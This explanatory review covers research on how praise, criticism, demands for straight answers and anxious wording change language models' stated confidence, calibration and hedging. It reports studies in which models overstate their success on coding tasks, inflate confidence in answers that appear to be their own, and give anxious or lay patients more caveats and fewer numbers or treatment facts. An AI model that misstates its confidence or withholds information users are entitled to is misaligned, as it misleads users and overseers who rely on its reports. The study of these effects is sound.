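The experiment is part of a larger study of 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, such as judging grammar or identifying causes, Zhang and colleagues defined a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. They then used three measures.

Association is the correlation between stated and internal confidence. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they show no such pattern. Closeness in size is the distance between the two on a common scale from 0 to 1. Calibration is the ECE of the stated confidence, which does not depend on internal confidence.

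A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose its internal confidence in three answers is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If it states 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, its stated confidence correlates perfectly with its internal confidence but is 0.3 higher each time. If it states 0.6 for all three, the stated and internal values are close, but a user can't tell which answer the model is least confident in. If stated and internal confidence are both 0.95 for every answer, they agree, but both are badly calibrated if the model is right only 60% of the time.

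The real models showed similar mismatches. In a task called Ruin Names, which asks for the funniest misspelling of an artist's or film's name, the correlation was high although accuracy was relatively low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence may have followed how familiar a spelling looked. They also compared models trained to follow instructions with base models, which have only learned to continue text. The instruction-trained models had a slightly higher average correlation (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that narrowly misses significance) but a clearly worse ECE (0.287 against 0.191).

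The correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged 0.135 across all settings, so the two were only weakly related even without praise or insults.

### Praise, criticism and nonsense

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on attitudes with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote three versions of each attitude and averaged the results. In a separate condition, they told the model to make its stated confidence match the probabilities computed in its final layer.

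| Added words | Example | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Praise | "Your last answer was perfect." | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Criticism | "That's total crap." | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Irrelevant remarks | "Square circles can run faster than triangles." | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to report internal probabilities | | 8.40 | 0.223 |

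Praise raised stated confidence by 0.38 points out of 10, or about four percentage points. Irrelevant remarks raised it 60% as much, and criticism slightly less than that. Most of the effect therefore fits the added-text explanation. Praise may contribute a little more, but Zhang and colleagues compared each addition only with the plain prompt, so they did not test whether praise differed from irrelevant remarks.

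The models don't seem to have treated praise and criticism as information about their accuracy. Praise could be a good reason for more confidence. One cue described the model as "very reliable at solving this task", which would be useful evidence if it were true. By the same reasoning, a model told that its last answer was full of mistakes should have become less confident, but average confidence rose after criticism.

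The correlation falls by a larger proportion. A correlation of 0.266 means the two signals share about 7% of their variation, and 0.130 means they share about 2%. Tested individually, all six changes after praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks are statistically significant. After a strict correction for the eight tests in the table, only the rise in confidence after praise and the falls in correlation after criticism and after irrelevant remarks remain significant.

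Zhang and colleagues report neither ECE nor accuracy for the added words, so these results don't measure calibration. They show only that stated confidence went up and tracked the internal probabilities less closely. Calibration probably got worse too, but that is an inference. The base models in the study had an average chance-corrected accuracy of about 0.41, which corresponds to 70% on two-option questions and 56% on four-option questions. If the three models here were similar, a stated confidence of 84% was already too high, and raising it would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy unless accuracy rose too.

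*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) measured ECE under emotional prompts, using the probabilities that coding models assigned to their output. Calibration changed slightly for some models, and the effect varied by model. ECE differed much more between models, from about 0.06 to 0.62. Because these were internal probabilities, the study could have missed a change in stated confidence.

The three models in the attitude experiment appear to be base models, judging by the names in Zhang and colleagues' list. Base models have not been trained for conversation, and the praise was part of the text they were given to continue, placed before a set of worked examples. ChatGPT or Claude might respond to praise quite differently.

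The request to report internal probabilities didn't significantly change the average rating or the correlation. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested a wider range of prompts meant to make the confidence in a model's wording match its internal uncertainty, and found much the same. The more advanced prompts improved a model's average score by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no prompt worked in every setting.

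### The lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel between the model's internal probabilities and the number the user reads. Information is lost when different probabilities are reported as the same number. If a model has internal confidence of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 in three answers and rates each one 9, nobody can recover their order from the ratings.

In the earlier ten-answer example, raising every figure by 0.1 left AUROC unchanged, but that holds only when the scale has room for the increase. Suppose a model rates its confidence in two wrong answers at 7 and 8 and in two right ones at 9 and 10, for a perfect AUROC of 1. If a compliment adds two points to each rating and the scale stops at 10, the ratings become 9, 10, 10 and 10. One wrong answer now ties with both right ones, and AUROC drops to 0.75. A framing that only inflates confidence can therefore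 also make the ratings less useful for picking out mistakes, most likely in models that already give high ratings.

Data from 363 settings support the account. Stated confidence correlated more strongly with internal confidence where the ratings were more widely spread, even after Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences in model, task and accuracy. Changes between model generations fit the pattern. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the spread of ratings in the 14-billion-parameter base model shrank from 1.23 points to 0.71, and the family's average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both the spread and the correlation increased.

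Prompts can also make confidence ratings bunch together. The base models saw two worked examples, each with a confidence rating. When both examples had the same rating, the models' ratings varied less and the correlation dropped. A very high rating in the examples made the models more likely to give ratings of 8 to 10.

Confidence ratings that vary widely can still be inaccurate. In the same analysis, a wider spread also went with a larger gap between stated and internal confidence, since ratings that vary more can be off by larger amounts. But varied ratings can be useful for ranking answers. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a rating from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

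It is less certain that bunching explains the effect of praise. The average rose from 8.43 to 8.81, closer to the ceiling, so some loss is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread of ratings after each kind of remark. The irrelevant remarks could also have scrambled the ratings without bunching them.

### Larger and smaller models

*Study of Output and Behavior of LLMs Using Confidence Framing*, a master's thesis (Parrilla, 2026), reports that the effect of encouragement depends on the model. Six models went through 1,080 trials on factual, logical, coding and cybersecurity questions. Some prompts praised the model's capability or gave it a grander role, while others expressed doubt. The confidence-boosting prompts produced more assertive and fluent answers. In larger proprietary models, they also reduced factual reliability and worsened "internal calibration", which they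 improved in small models.

The contrast would matter a great deal if it held up, because most people use the larger models. But the thesis's abstract doesn't give the size of either change or define "internal calibration". The phrase could mean the match between confidence and correctness, or the match between stated confidence and token probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues found that these can diverge. The sample is also small. If the trials divide evenly, each model answered 45 questions per subject across all the framings. The abstract reports highly significant results from the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores differ but doesn't measure by how much.

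The role-playing part does have a precedent. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B with personas such as an expert or a layperson. The models' stated confidence changed to fit the stereotype of each persona, but their accuracy stayed the same.

Parrilla's clearest result is that prompts expressing doubt raised the share of cybersecurity questions the models refused to answer from 43.3% to 71.1%. A model may refuse because of a safety rule, not because it is less sure of the facts. Refusals also complicate any calibration score that excludes them. If a prompt expressing doubt makes a model refuse the questions it would have got wrong, the remaining answers will look more reliable even though the model's confidence in them hasn't changed.

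The improvement in small models may occur simply because some of them are underconfident to begin with. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 0.47 on judgements about emotions but was right 84% of the time. Its token probabilities, by contrast, were too high. Encouragement that raised its stated confidence would improve calibration, even if it did so equally for right and wrong answers.

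### A lower number or a better one

The same problem arises with prompts that lower confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) worked out how to tell a uniform shift in confidence from a real gain in information. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each solution was correct. All three greatly overestimated their success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

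Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the code was correct. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. To see why, they compared how far the estimates had dropped for code that worked and code that failed:

| Model | Drop for working code | Drop for failed code | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
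| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55, 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex just lowered all its estimates. Mathematically rescaling its original estimates worked much better, giving an ECE of 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for code that failed, which would suggest better judgement, but with only 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

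Asking a model to look for bugs also changes its task as well as the tone of the prompt. The reviewing models took 23.4 steps on average, up from 12.7, and in one case the extra steps revealed a real omission that the standard review had missed. A prompt that asks for specific checks could therefore plausibly improve calibration. An insult doesn't give a model a comparable task, and the criticism in Zhang and colleagues' experiment contained no instruction to check anything.

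### Rewording the prompt

A change of four percentage points after praise means little without knowing how much confidence moves when someone rewords a prompt for no particular reason. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured this with 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They wrote ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and kept only the cases in which the answer had the same meaning. For $N$ questions, their robustness score is

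$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

where $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidence in question $i$ across the versions. A score of 1 means that confidence never moves.

Stated confidence scored 0.986, so it typically varied by only 1.4 percentage points. When Xia and colleagues reworded the confidence question, the score fell to 0.913, a typical variation of 8.7 points. The rewordings changed the scale or asked for "certainty" or "probability" instead of "confidence". These figures describe variation on single questions, which can cancel out in an average, so they aren't directly comparable with the four-point rise after praise. They do show that a study of tone has to keep the wording of the confidence question identical.

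Steady ratings are good only if they still change when they should. Xia and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence changed across different sampled answers to the same question. On average, it differed by only 3 to 8 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, so a model might be about as confident in "Paris" as in "Lyon".

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found something similar when they gave five small open models answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models rated correct answers an average of 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, but rated the correct answer lower in 22% of the pairs. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted alternative form of a correct answer with its standard form raised stated confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the average difference between correct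 and wrong answers.

Internal confidence also varies with the prompt, so it is not a fixed reference point. Kim and Kang took answers that the models had already given and measured the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and its probability. The ranking changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the shift came from the instruction, and the position of the answer made little difference.

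This makes the fall in correlation after praise harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured both the internal probabilities and the ratings with the praise in the prompt, so the praise could have affected both. In base models, average internal confidence rose from 0.569 to 0.617 when the prompt no longer asked for a rating, which shows that changing the prompt can affect these models' internal probabilities.

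Still, overconfidence does not come only from one particular wording of the confidence question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the parts of a small Qwen model that inflate its stated confidence, then repeated the search with three other wordings. At least three of the top five parts were the same each time.

Stated confidence is not always worse calibrated than token probability. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on a multiple-choice exam and found them about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse in African languages (ECE 0.561, against 0.429 for token probability). Token probability was better at ranking the answers in both cases, as the lossy-channel account would predict.

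### Confidence in the model's own answers

Whether an answer appears to come from the model or the user can matter more than praise. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer. The answer appeared in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, and the model then judged whether it was correct.

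The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Their confidence was higher by an average of 16 points when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they gave a percentage, and 27 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Their calibration was also worse, with expected calibration error (ECE) higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers that appeared in its own turn, by 8 to 22 points.

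One explanation is that a model is more confident in an answer it would have chosen anyway. Kim and Kang found a small effect of this kind. Without any hint about authorship, models stated 4.4 points more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put all four options in the model's turn, including those it would never have picked, so the larger effect can't come only from agreement. The wording may explain part of it, since the percentage question used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

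The result also suggests that sycophancy wasn't the main influence on the models' confidence, since it should have made them more confident in the user's answers. But the user in this experiment expressed no attachment to the answer and no feelings towards the model, so the finding doesn't rule out flattery when a user expresses affection for the model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's text before asking for a confidence rating, which requires no access to the model's internals. The tenant could paste "The landlord will deduct the unpaid rent" into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be true. This should reduce the inflation but won't remove it. Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, it added up to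 between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

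## Hedging language: what removes it and whether the doubt goes too

Most people never ask a chatbot for a confidence rating, so they can judge its confidence only from its wording. A prompt can change that wording a great deal. When hedges disappear, users lose information to the extent that the hedges reflected real doubt, which they often did only weakly.

### Three ways to measure hedging

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "likely" and "unclear", along with any form of "seem" or "appear". The paper doesn't count a match if a word such as "not" or "never" is among the three words before it.

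In the cautious answer about the tenant's deposit, this list would catch "probably" and "may" but miss "the rules vary" and "I'm not a lawyer". It would also count the "may" in "you may sublet the flat", which gives permission, and ignore "not likely", which still expresses doubt. Some programs reduce the count to a yes or no. The one in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) labels a response unhedged only if it contains no markers, so it treats a response with one "may" the same as one full of caveats.

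Another method is to have a second language model judge the answer against a rubric. This can detect hedges such as "it depends on your lease", but the scores vary with how researchers set up the judge. In *MetaFaith*, the judge's ratings of short hedged answers correlated at 0.67 with human ratings. An earlier study's setup reached 0.21 on the same test.

Judges also need a rule for answers such as "There is not enough information". The *MetaFaith* judge rates these as fully decisive, with a score of 1, but Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give refusals a 0. *MetaFaith* leaves refusals out of its final score, but a study that included them could count "I don't know" as extreme confidence.

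The third method converts hedges into probabilities. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and its estimates typically differed from the average human rating by about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's differed by about 14 when they simply asked it for a number. But the average doesn't show how much readers disagree, and Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

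Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people to assign expressions of confidence a range instead of a single number. English speakers' ranges averaged 23 points wide. Japanese speakers gave the most confident expressions lower values than speakers of the other six languages did.

Human ratings show what a phrase means to readers, which may differ from how reliable a model is when it uses the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings for 115 phrases, then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers on science questions. People rated "very likely" at 0.85 and "I think" at 0.63. The fitted values were 0.36 and 0.71, so "I think" was the better sign of a right answer. The fitted values look like ranks, since they are all multiples of 1/31,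 so 0.36 should not be read as 36% accuracy. But the reversed order suggests that human ratings can mislead when applied to a model. On school mathematics, the human ratings separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, while the fitted values reached about 0.6.

Rewriting an answer can also change its hedges without changing what the model knows. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a table of phrases in reverse, picking hedges that suit a target level of confidence. A model then rewrites the answer to match, with instructions to preserve its meaning.

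### Demanding a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) reports that prompt wording has a large effect on hedging. The experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions, each worded three ways, for a total of 900 answers. Half the questions were subjective, such as "Is remote work better than office work?" The other half were factual, such as who wrote *Hamlet*.

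In the friendly version, the user said they would appreciate the model's perspective and added "feel free to share any caveats or nuances you think are important". The plain version was just the question. In the demanding version, the user said "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini scored each answer for hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (no commitment to any answer).

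| Average hedging score (0–4) | Friendly, caveats invited | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Objective questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini, all questions | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all questions | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all questions | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

On subjective questions, the demand removed almost three-quarters of the hedging in answers to the plain question. Asked for the best programming language for beginners, a model told the friendly user that the answer "often depends on their goals" and recommended more than one language. It flatly told the demanding user that the answer was Python.

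Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the difference of almost two points between the friendly and demanding versions. A person who scored 100 of the answers gave the same score as GPT-4o mini on 67 and came within one point on 92.

The friendly version produced the most hedges, more even than the plain one, so the experiment gives no sign that warmth by itself removes them. It doesn't show that warmth adds hedges either, because the friendly version also invited caveats. The demanding version also mixes tone with instruction, since it is brusque and forbids qualifiers. The paper says its prompts avoid explicit instructions not to hedge, but "no maybes, no qualifiers" is surely such an instruction.

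To separate tone from instruction, an experiment would also need a friendly request for a straight answer and a brusque request for caveats. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* describes an audit for topics on which a model states disputed claims as fact. This audit avoids part of the problem because the auditor may not tell the model to be certain or to avoid hedging.

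The friendly version raised hedging on objective questions by 0.74 points, nearly as much as on subjective questions (0.79). The paper describes hedging on objective questions as close to zero regardless of framing, but that is true only of the plain and demanding versions. Some of the extra caveats were accurate, such as one answer's note that the boiling point of water changes with atmospheric pressure. All three models hedged heavily on the number of continents, which does depend on the convention used.

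With the plain question, Claude's average was only 0.09 points above the other two models, which is weak support for the paper's claim that Claude is the most cautious by default. Most of Claude's lead came from the friendly version, so the main difference was its stronger response to an invitation to add caveats.

Asked for a straight answer on whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude replied in one case that it is not, then criticised its own reply: "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading." The answer scored 3 for hedging, but would have scored 0 if it had stopped after the first sentence. The paper suggests that hedging can move from before an answer to after it. But this was the only answer of its kind among the 900, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not describe what produced it.

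The experiment did not measure correctness. Its subjective questions have no correct answers, and most of its objective ones were so easy that the models had little to be unsure about. It therefore leaves out the case that matters most for calibration, a hard question with a known answer, where removing "probably" could hide real doubt.

### Matching the wording to the doubt

A model expresses uncertainty faithfully if its wording matches its internal confidence. Faithful wording can still be badly calibrated, as when a model confidently believes a misconception and states it flatly. A model can also have well-calibrated internal confidence that its wording doesn't reflect. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model whose confidence scores match its accuracy exactly but whose every answer reads "The answer is X", so the user can't tell which answers are guesses.

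To measure faithfulness, the *MetaFaith* team split each answer into separate claims. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two, and only the second has a hedge. A judge model rated how decisively the answer stated each claim, from 0 to 1. To estimate internal confidence, the team sampled 20 more answers to the same question and checked what share of them agreed with the claim. The faithfulness of an answer with $N$ claims $A_n$ is

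$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose half of the sampled answers are that the landlord will deduct the rent. If the model tells the tenant "The landlord will deduct the rent", its decisiveness is 1, its internal confidence is 0.5, and $F$ is 0.5. If it instead answers "It's about even whether the landlord will deduct the rent", $F$ would be close to 1.

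The overall score averages $F$ over ten levels of internal confidence, weighted equally. This stops a model from scoring well just because its internal confidence is high on most answers. A model that never hedges scores $1 - |1 - v| = v$ at internal confidence $v$, which averages 0.5 over the range.

Without any instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often didn't hedge even when their sampled answers disagreed, so an affectionate prompt may have few hedges to remove on factual questions.

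A simple instruction to hedge when uncertain helped. The team then tested 12 more elaborate strategies on top of that instruction, using five models and three sets of factual questions. Several resemble the emotional framings that people use:

| Added to the instruction to hedge | Change in faithfulness across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model has a "shy and bashful" personality | −0.04 to +0.04 |
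| It will get a reward if its wording matches its confidence | +0.04 to +0.07 |
| It has recently made an overconfident mistake | −0.01 to +0.07 |
| It is a light bulb that dims when it is unsure | −0.02 to +0.07 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | +0.02 to +0.08 |

The shy personality made no difference on average. The promise of a reward helped every model a little, but that prompt also included an instruction not to sound more certain than the model was. The prompts about shyness, the recent mistake and the light bulb included similar advice about hedging, so the effects of tone and instruction can't be separated here either. The gains may also be slightly inflated because, for most strategies, the team tried five to ten wordings and reported the one with the best average score, much as Li and colleagues did with their emotional sentences.

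The team's own method worked better. It tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can accurately sense its own confidence, and asks it to express that confidence in its answers. The most effective version also gives it a list of hedges with probabilities, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.69 for "probably". This raised average faithfulness across ten sets of questions by up to 0.24 over the simple instruction to hedge, and largely preserved accuracy. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of response sets, and 83% of the time they preferred the way responses to the new prompts communicated confidence.

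The team also tested the list of hedges without the description of the model's self-knowledge. On a set of trivia questions, the list alone accounted for half to four-fifths of the gain. The flattering description added 0.03 to 0.07. A compliment paired with a specific task may therefore help slightly, although the description also included instructions.

A higher score doesn't prove that a model hedges where it is unsure. Under the formula above, a model that worded every claim as a 50/50 guess would score 0.75, because its decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by only 0.25 on average. The best result on the trivia questions was also 0.75, which GPT-4o mini reached from 0.57. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more hedging overall, without better judgement about where to hedge. A measure of discrimination would help to settle this, as it does for numerical confidence.

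Training is another option. Tao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on answers whose hedges matched its semantic uncertainty. On a set of factual questions, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73. A similar method by Eikema and colleagues, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, also improved the calibration of hedges, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards during training for the same purpose.

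Models may need this help because they don't automatically learn to hedge as they develop internal uncertainty. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a classical Chinese language model trained from scratch only to predict text. The model's internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but the model never expressed it in words.

### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

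*MetaFaith* judges hedges by what they mean to people. But a model could have its own consistent usage, in which "perhaps" always means that it is fairly sure, and a reader who learned that usage could still tell how confident the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models hedge consistently in this way, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

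For each marker $E$, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the $S$ sentences that contained it:

$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E} \text{conf}(s)$$

MIC stands for marker internal confidence. If "likely" appears in three sentences with internal confidence of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its MIC is 0.7. Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too, and estimated internal confidence from agreement among sampled answers.

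The confidence level behind each marker was fairly stable within a task. A marker's value, estimated from one set of questions, differed from the model's internal confidence on similar questions by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. So "likely" may reflect a different level of confidence in an answer about trivia than in an answer about science.

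Different markers also reflected similar levels of confidence. Within a task, the standard deviation of their values was only 8% to 29% of the average. If a model's markers averaged 0.7, most would lie within 0.06 to 0.20 of that figure. Larger models used their markers more consistently but did not distinguish between them any better.

The order of the markers seemed more reliable, with a correlation of at least 0.68 between rankings on different tasks for most models, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed at about 0.78 for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

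A user may therefore learn little from whether a model writes "likely" or "probably", but more from whether it hedges at all. A prompt that removes every caveat removes that information. Liu and Cohan also found that markers with lower internal confidence tended to appear in wrong answers, so hedges carry some information about whether an answer is correct.

A metacognitive prompt like those in *MetaFaith* brought the markers' values closer together in all four models they tried it on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the relative spread fell from 29% to 13%. This adds to the doubt about what *MetaFaith* scores measure, because a prompt can make hedges look more appropriate to people while making them less distinct as signals of the model's internal confidence.

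### What a user loses

Tao and colleagues tested whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of hard factual questions, the hedges in ordinary answers from ten models had an average AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. When the models were told to hedge when uncertain, the average rose to 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5 improved only from 0.50 to 0.53. These figures treat a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the separation comes from refusals rather than hedges.

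The cost of removing hedges depends on how informative they are. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and half or nearly half of them contain a hedge:

| | Hedges unrelated to errors | Hedges that follow errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 30 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 60% | 29% |
| Accuracy of flat answers | 60% | 83% |
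| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers stated flatly | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong answers stated flatly once all hedges are gone | 40 | 40 |

When hedges are unrelated to errors, removing them takes away no information about which answers to check, but it doubles the number of wrong answers that sound certain. It also removes a justified general warning, since the model is wrong 40% of the time. When hedges are more common on wrong answers, the user loses both that warning and a good way to find the mistakes.

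With ordinary prompts, most of the models that Tao and colleagues tested were closer to the first case. Making such a model sound more direct may therefore remove little useful information, but it still makes the wrong answers more convincing. More useful information is lost with a model such as Claude Sonnet 4 that has been told to hedge when uncertain.

Someone who is tired of disclaimers could ask the model to hedge only where it is unsure, rather than to drop all caveats. That kind of instruction improved both calibration and discrimination in all ten models.

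## Uncertainty disclosure to anxious users and on serious matters

A reply can contain many hedges and still leave out the probability the user needs. Suppose a patient writes, "My doctor said a serious reaction to this drug is rare. I'm terrified. What does rare mean?" A model could reply that everyone is different, that "rare" generally means unlikely but can vary, and that the patient may want to raise any worries with a doctor. It could instead reply, "On European drug labels, 'rare' means 1 to 10 people in every 10,000. Your doctor may use the word more loosely, so you could ask for the actual figure." The second reply hedges less but discloses more about both the risk and what the model doesn't know.

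### Anxious questions get fewer numbers

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested four commercial models in March 2025, giving each one 800 patient-style prompts about ten words or phrases such as "rare", "common" and "very likely". The prompts varied in how severe the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. The study counted the replies that gave no number for the phrase.

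| Replies without a number | All prompts | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Across the four models, anxious wording multiplied the odds that a reply left out a number by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. If a model left out the number half the time, multiplying the odds by 4.63 would raise that to 82%. The first column includes the anxious prompts, so comparing against it understates the effect of anxious wording. If half the prompts were anxious, Claude left out the number in about 19% of replies to calm patients and 43% of replies to anxious ones.

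Anxious wording also made replies 69% longer and slightly easier to read, though they contained fewer numbers. Most patients would probably prefer the numbers. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. In 10 of the 12 samples that covered preferences, most participants preferred numbers, alone or with words.

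Doctors use these words loosely, which could be a good reason for a model to withhold a number, but that reason applies just as much when the patient is calm. The models were also able to give numbers when Jackson and colleagues, in a second experiment, added a standing instruction to state a single probability. The team used those figures to study the probability the models attached to each phrase. The experiments varied only anxiety and severity, so they don't show that the emotion itself made the difference. Any extra words might have had some of the same effect.

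The models' estimates were often far from official definitions. On average, they put "rare" at 4.2%, while the European Commission's guidance on side effects defines it as 0.01% to 0.1%. If 10,000 people took a drug, 4.2% would mean 420 reactions, while the official definition would mean at most 10. Lay people overestimate even more, putting "rare" at 10% on average. For "common", which officially means 1% to 10%, the models' averages ranged from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini. Jackson and colleagues conclude that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings.

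The numbers also changed significantly with anxious wording or severity in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and phrase. A patient who did get a number might therefore have got a different one if they had sounded calmer.

All four models are now several generations old, and at least one newer model matches words to probabilities much better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models on simulated predictions, using a seven-step likelihood scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices differed from expert definitions by an average of only 8 percentage points. It did much worse at describing how uncertain the prediction itself was, scoring 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for likelihood. Like the other models, it kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data. Raising the stakes, for example from restaurant bookings to cancer,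 had no systematic effect. But the models had to choose a phrase, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 would volunteer a number to a frightened patient.

### More caveats and less information

More recent models still give patients more caveats and less information than clinicians get. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases from three points of view: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They collected 35,055 replies from 41 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians.

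Patients also heard less about treatment. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models recommended the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to caregivers and 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of replies recommended it, so the models had the information.

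Some of this difference is sensible, because patients can't prescribe drugs for themselves. It is also not clearly an effect of tone, because several things changed at once. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in medical shorthand, while the patient's was casual and misspelled. Still, the results show that a model can add caveats and leave out information in the same reply.

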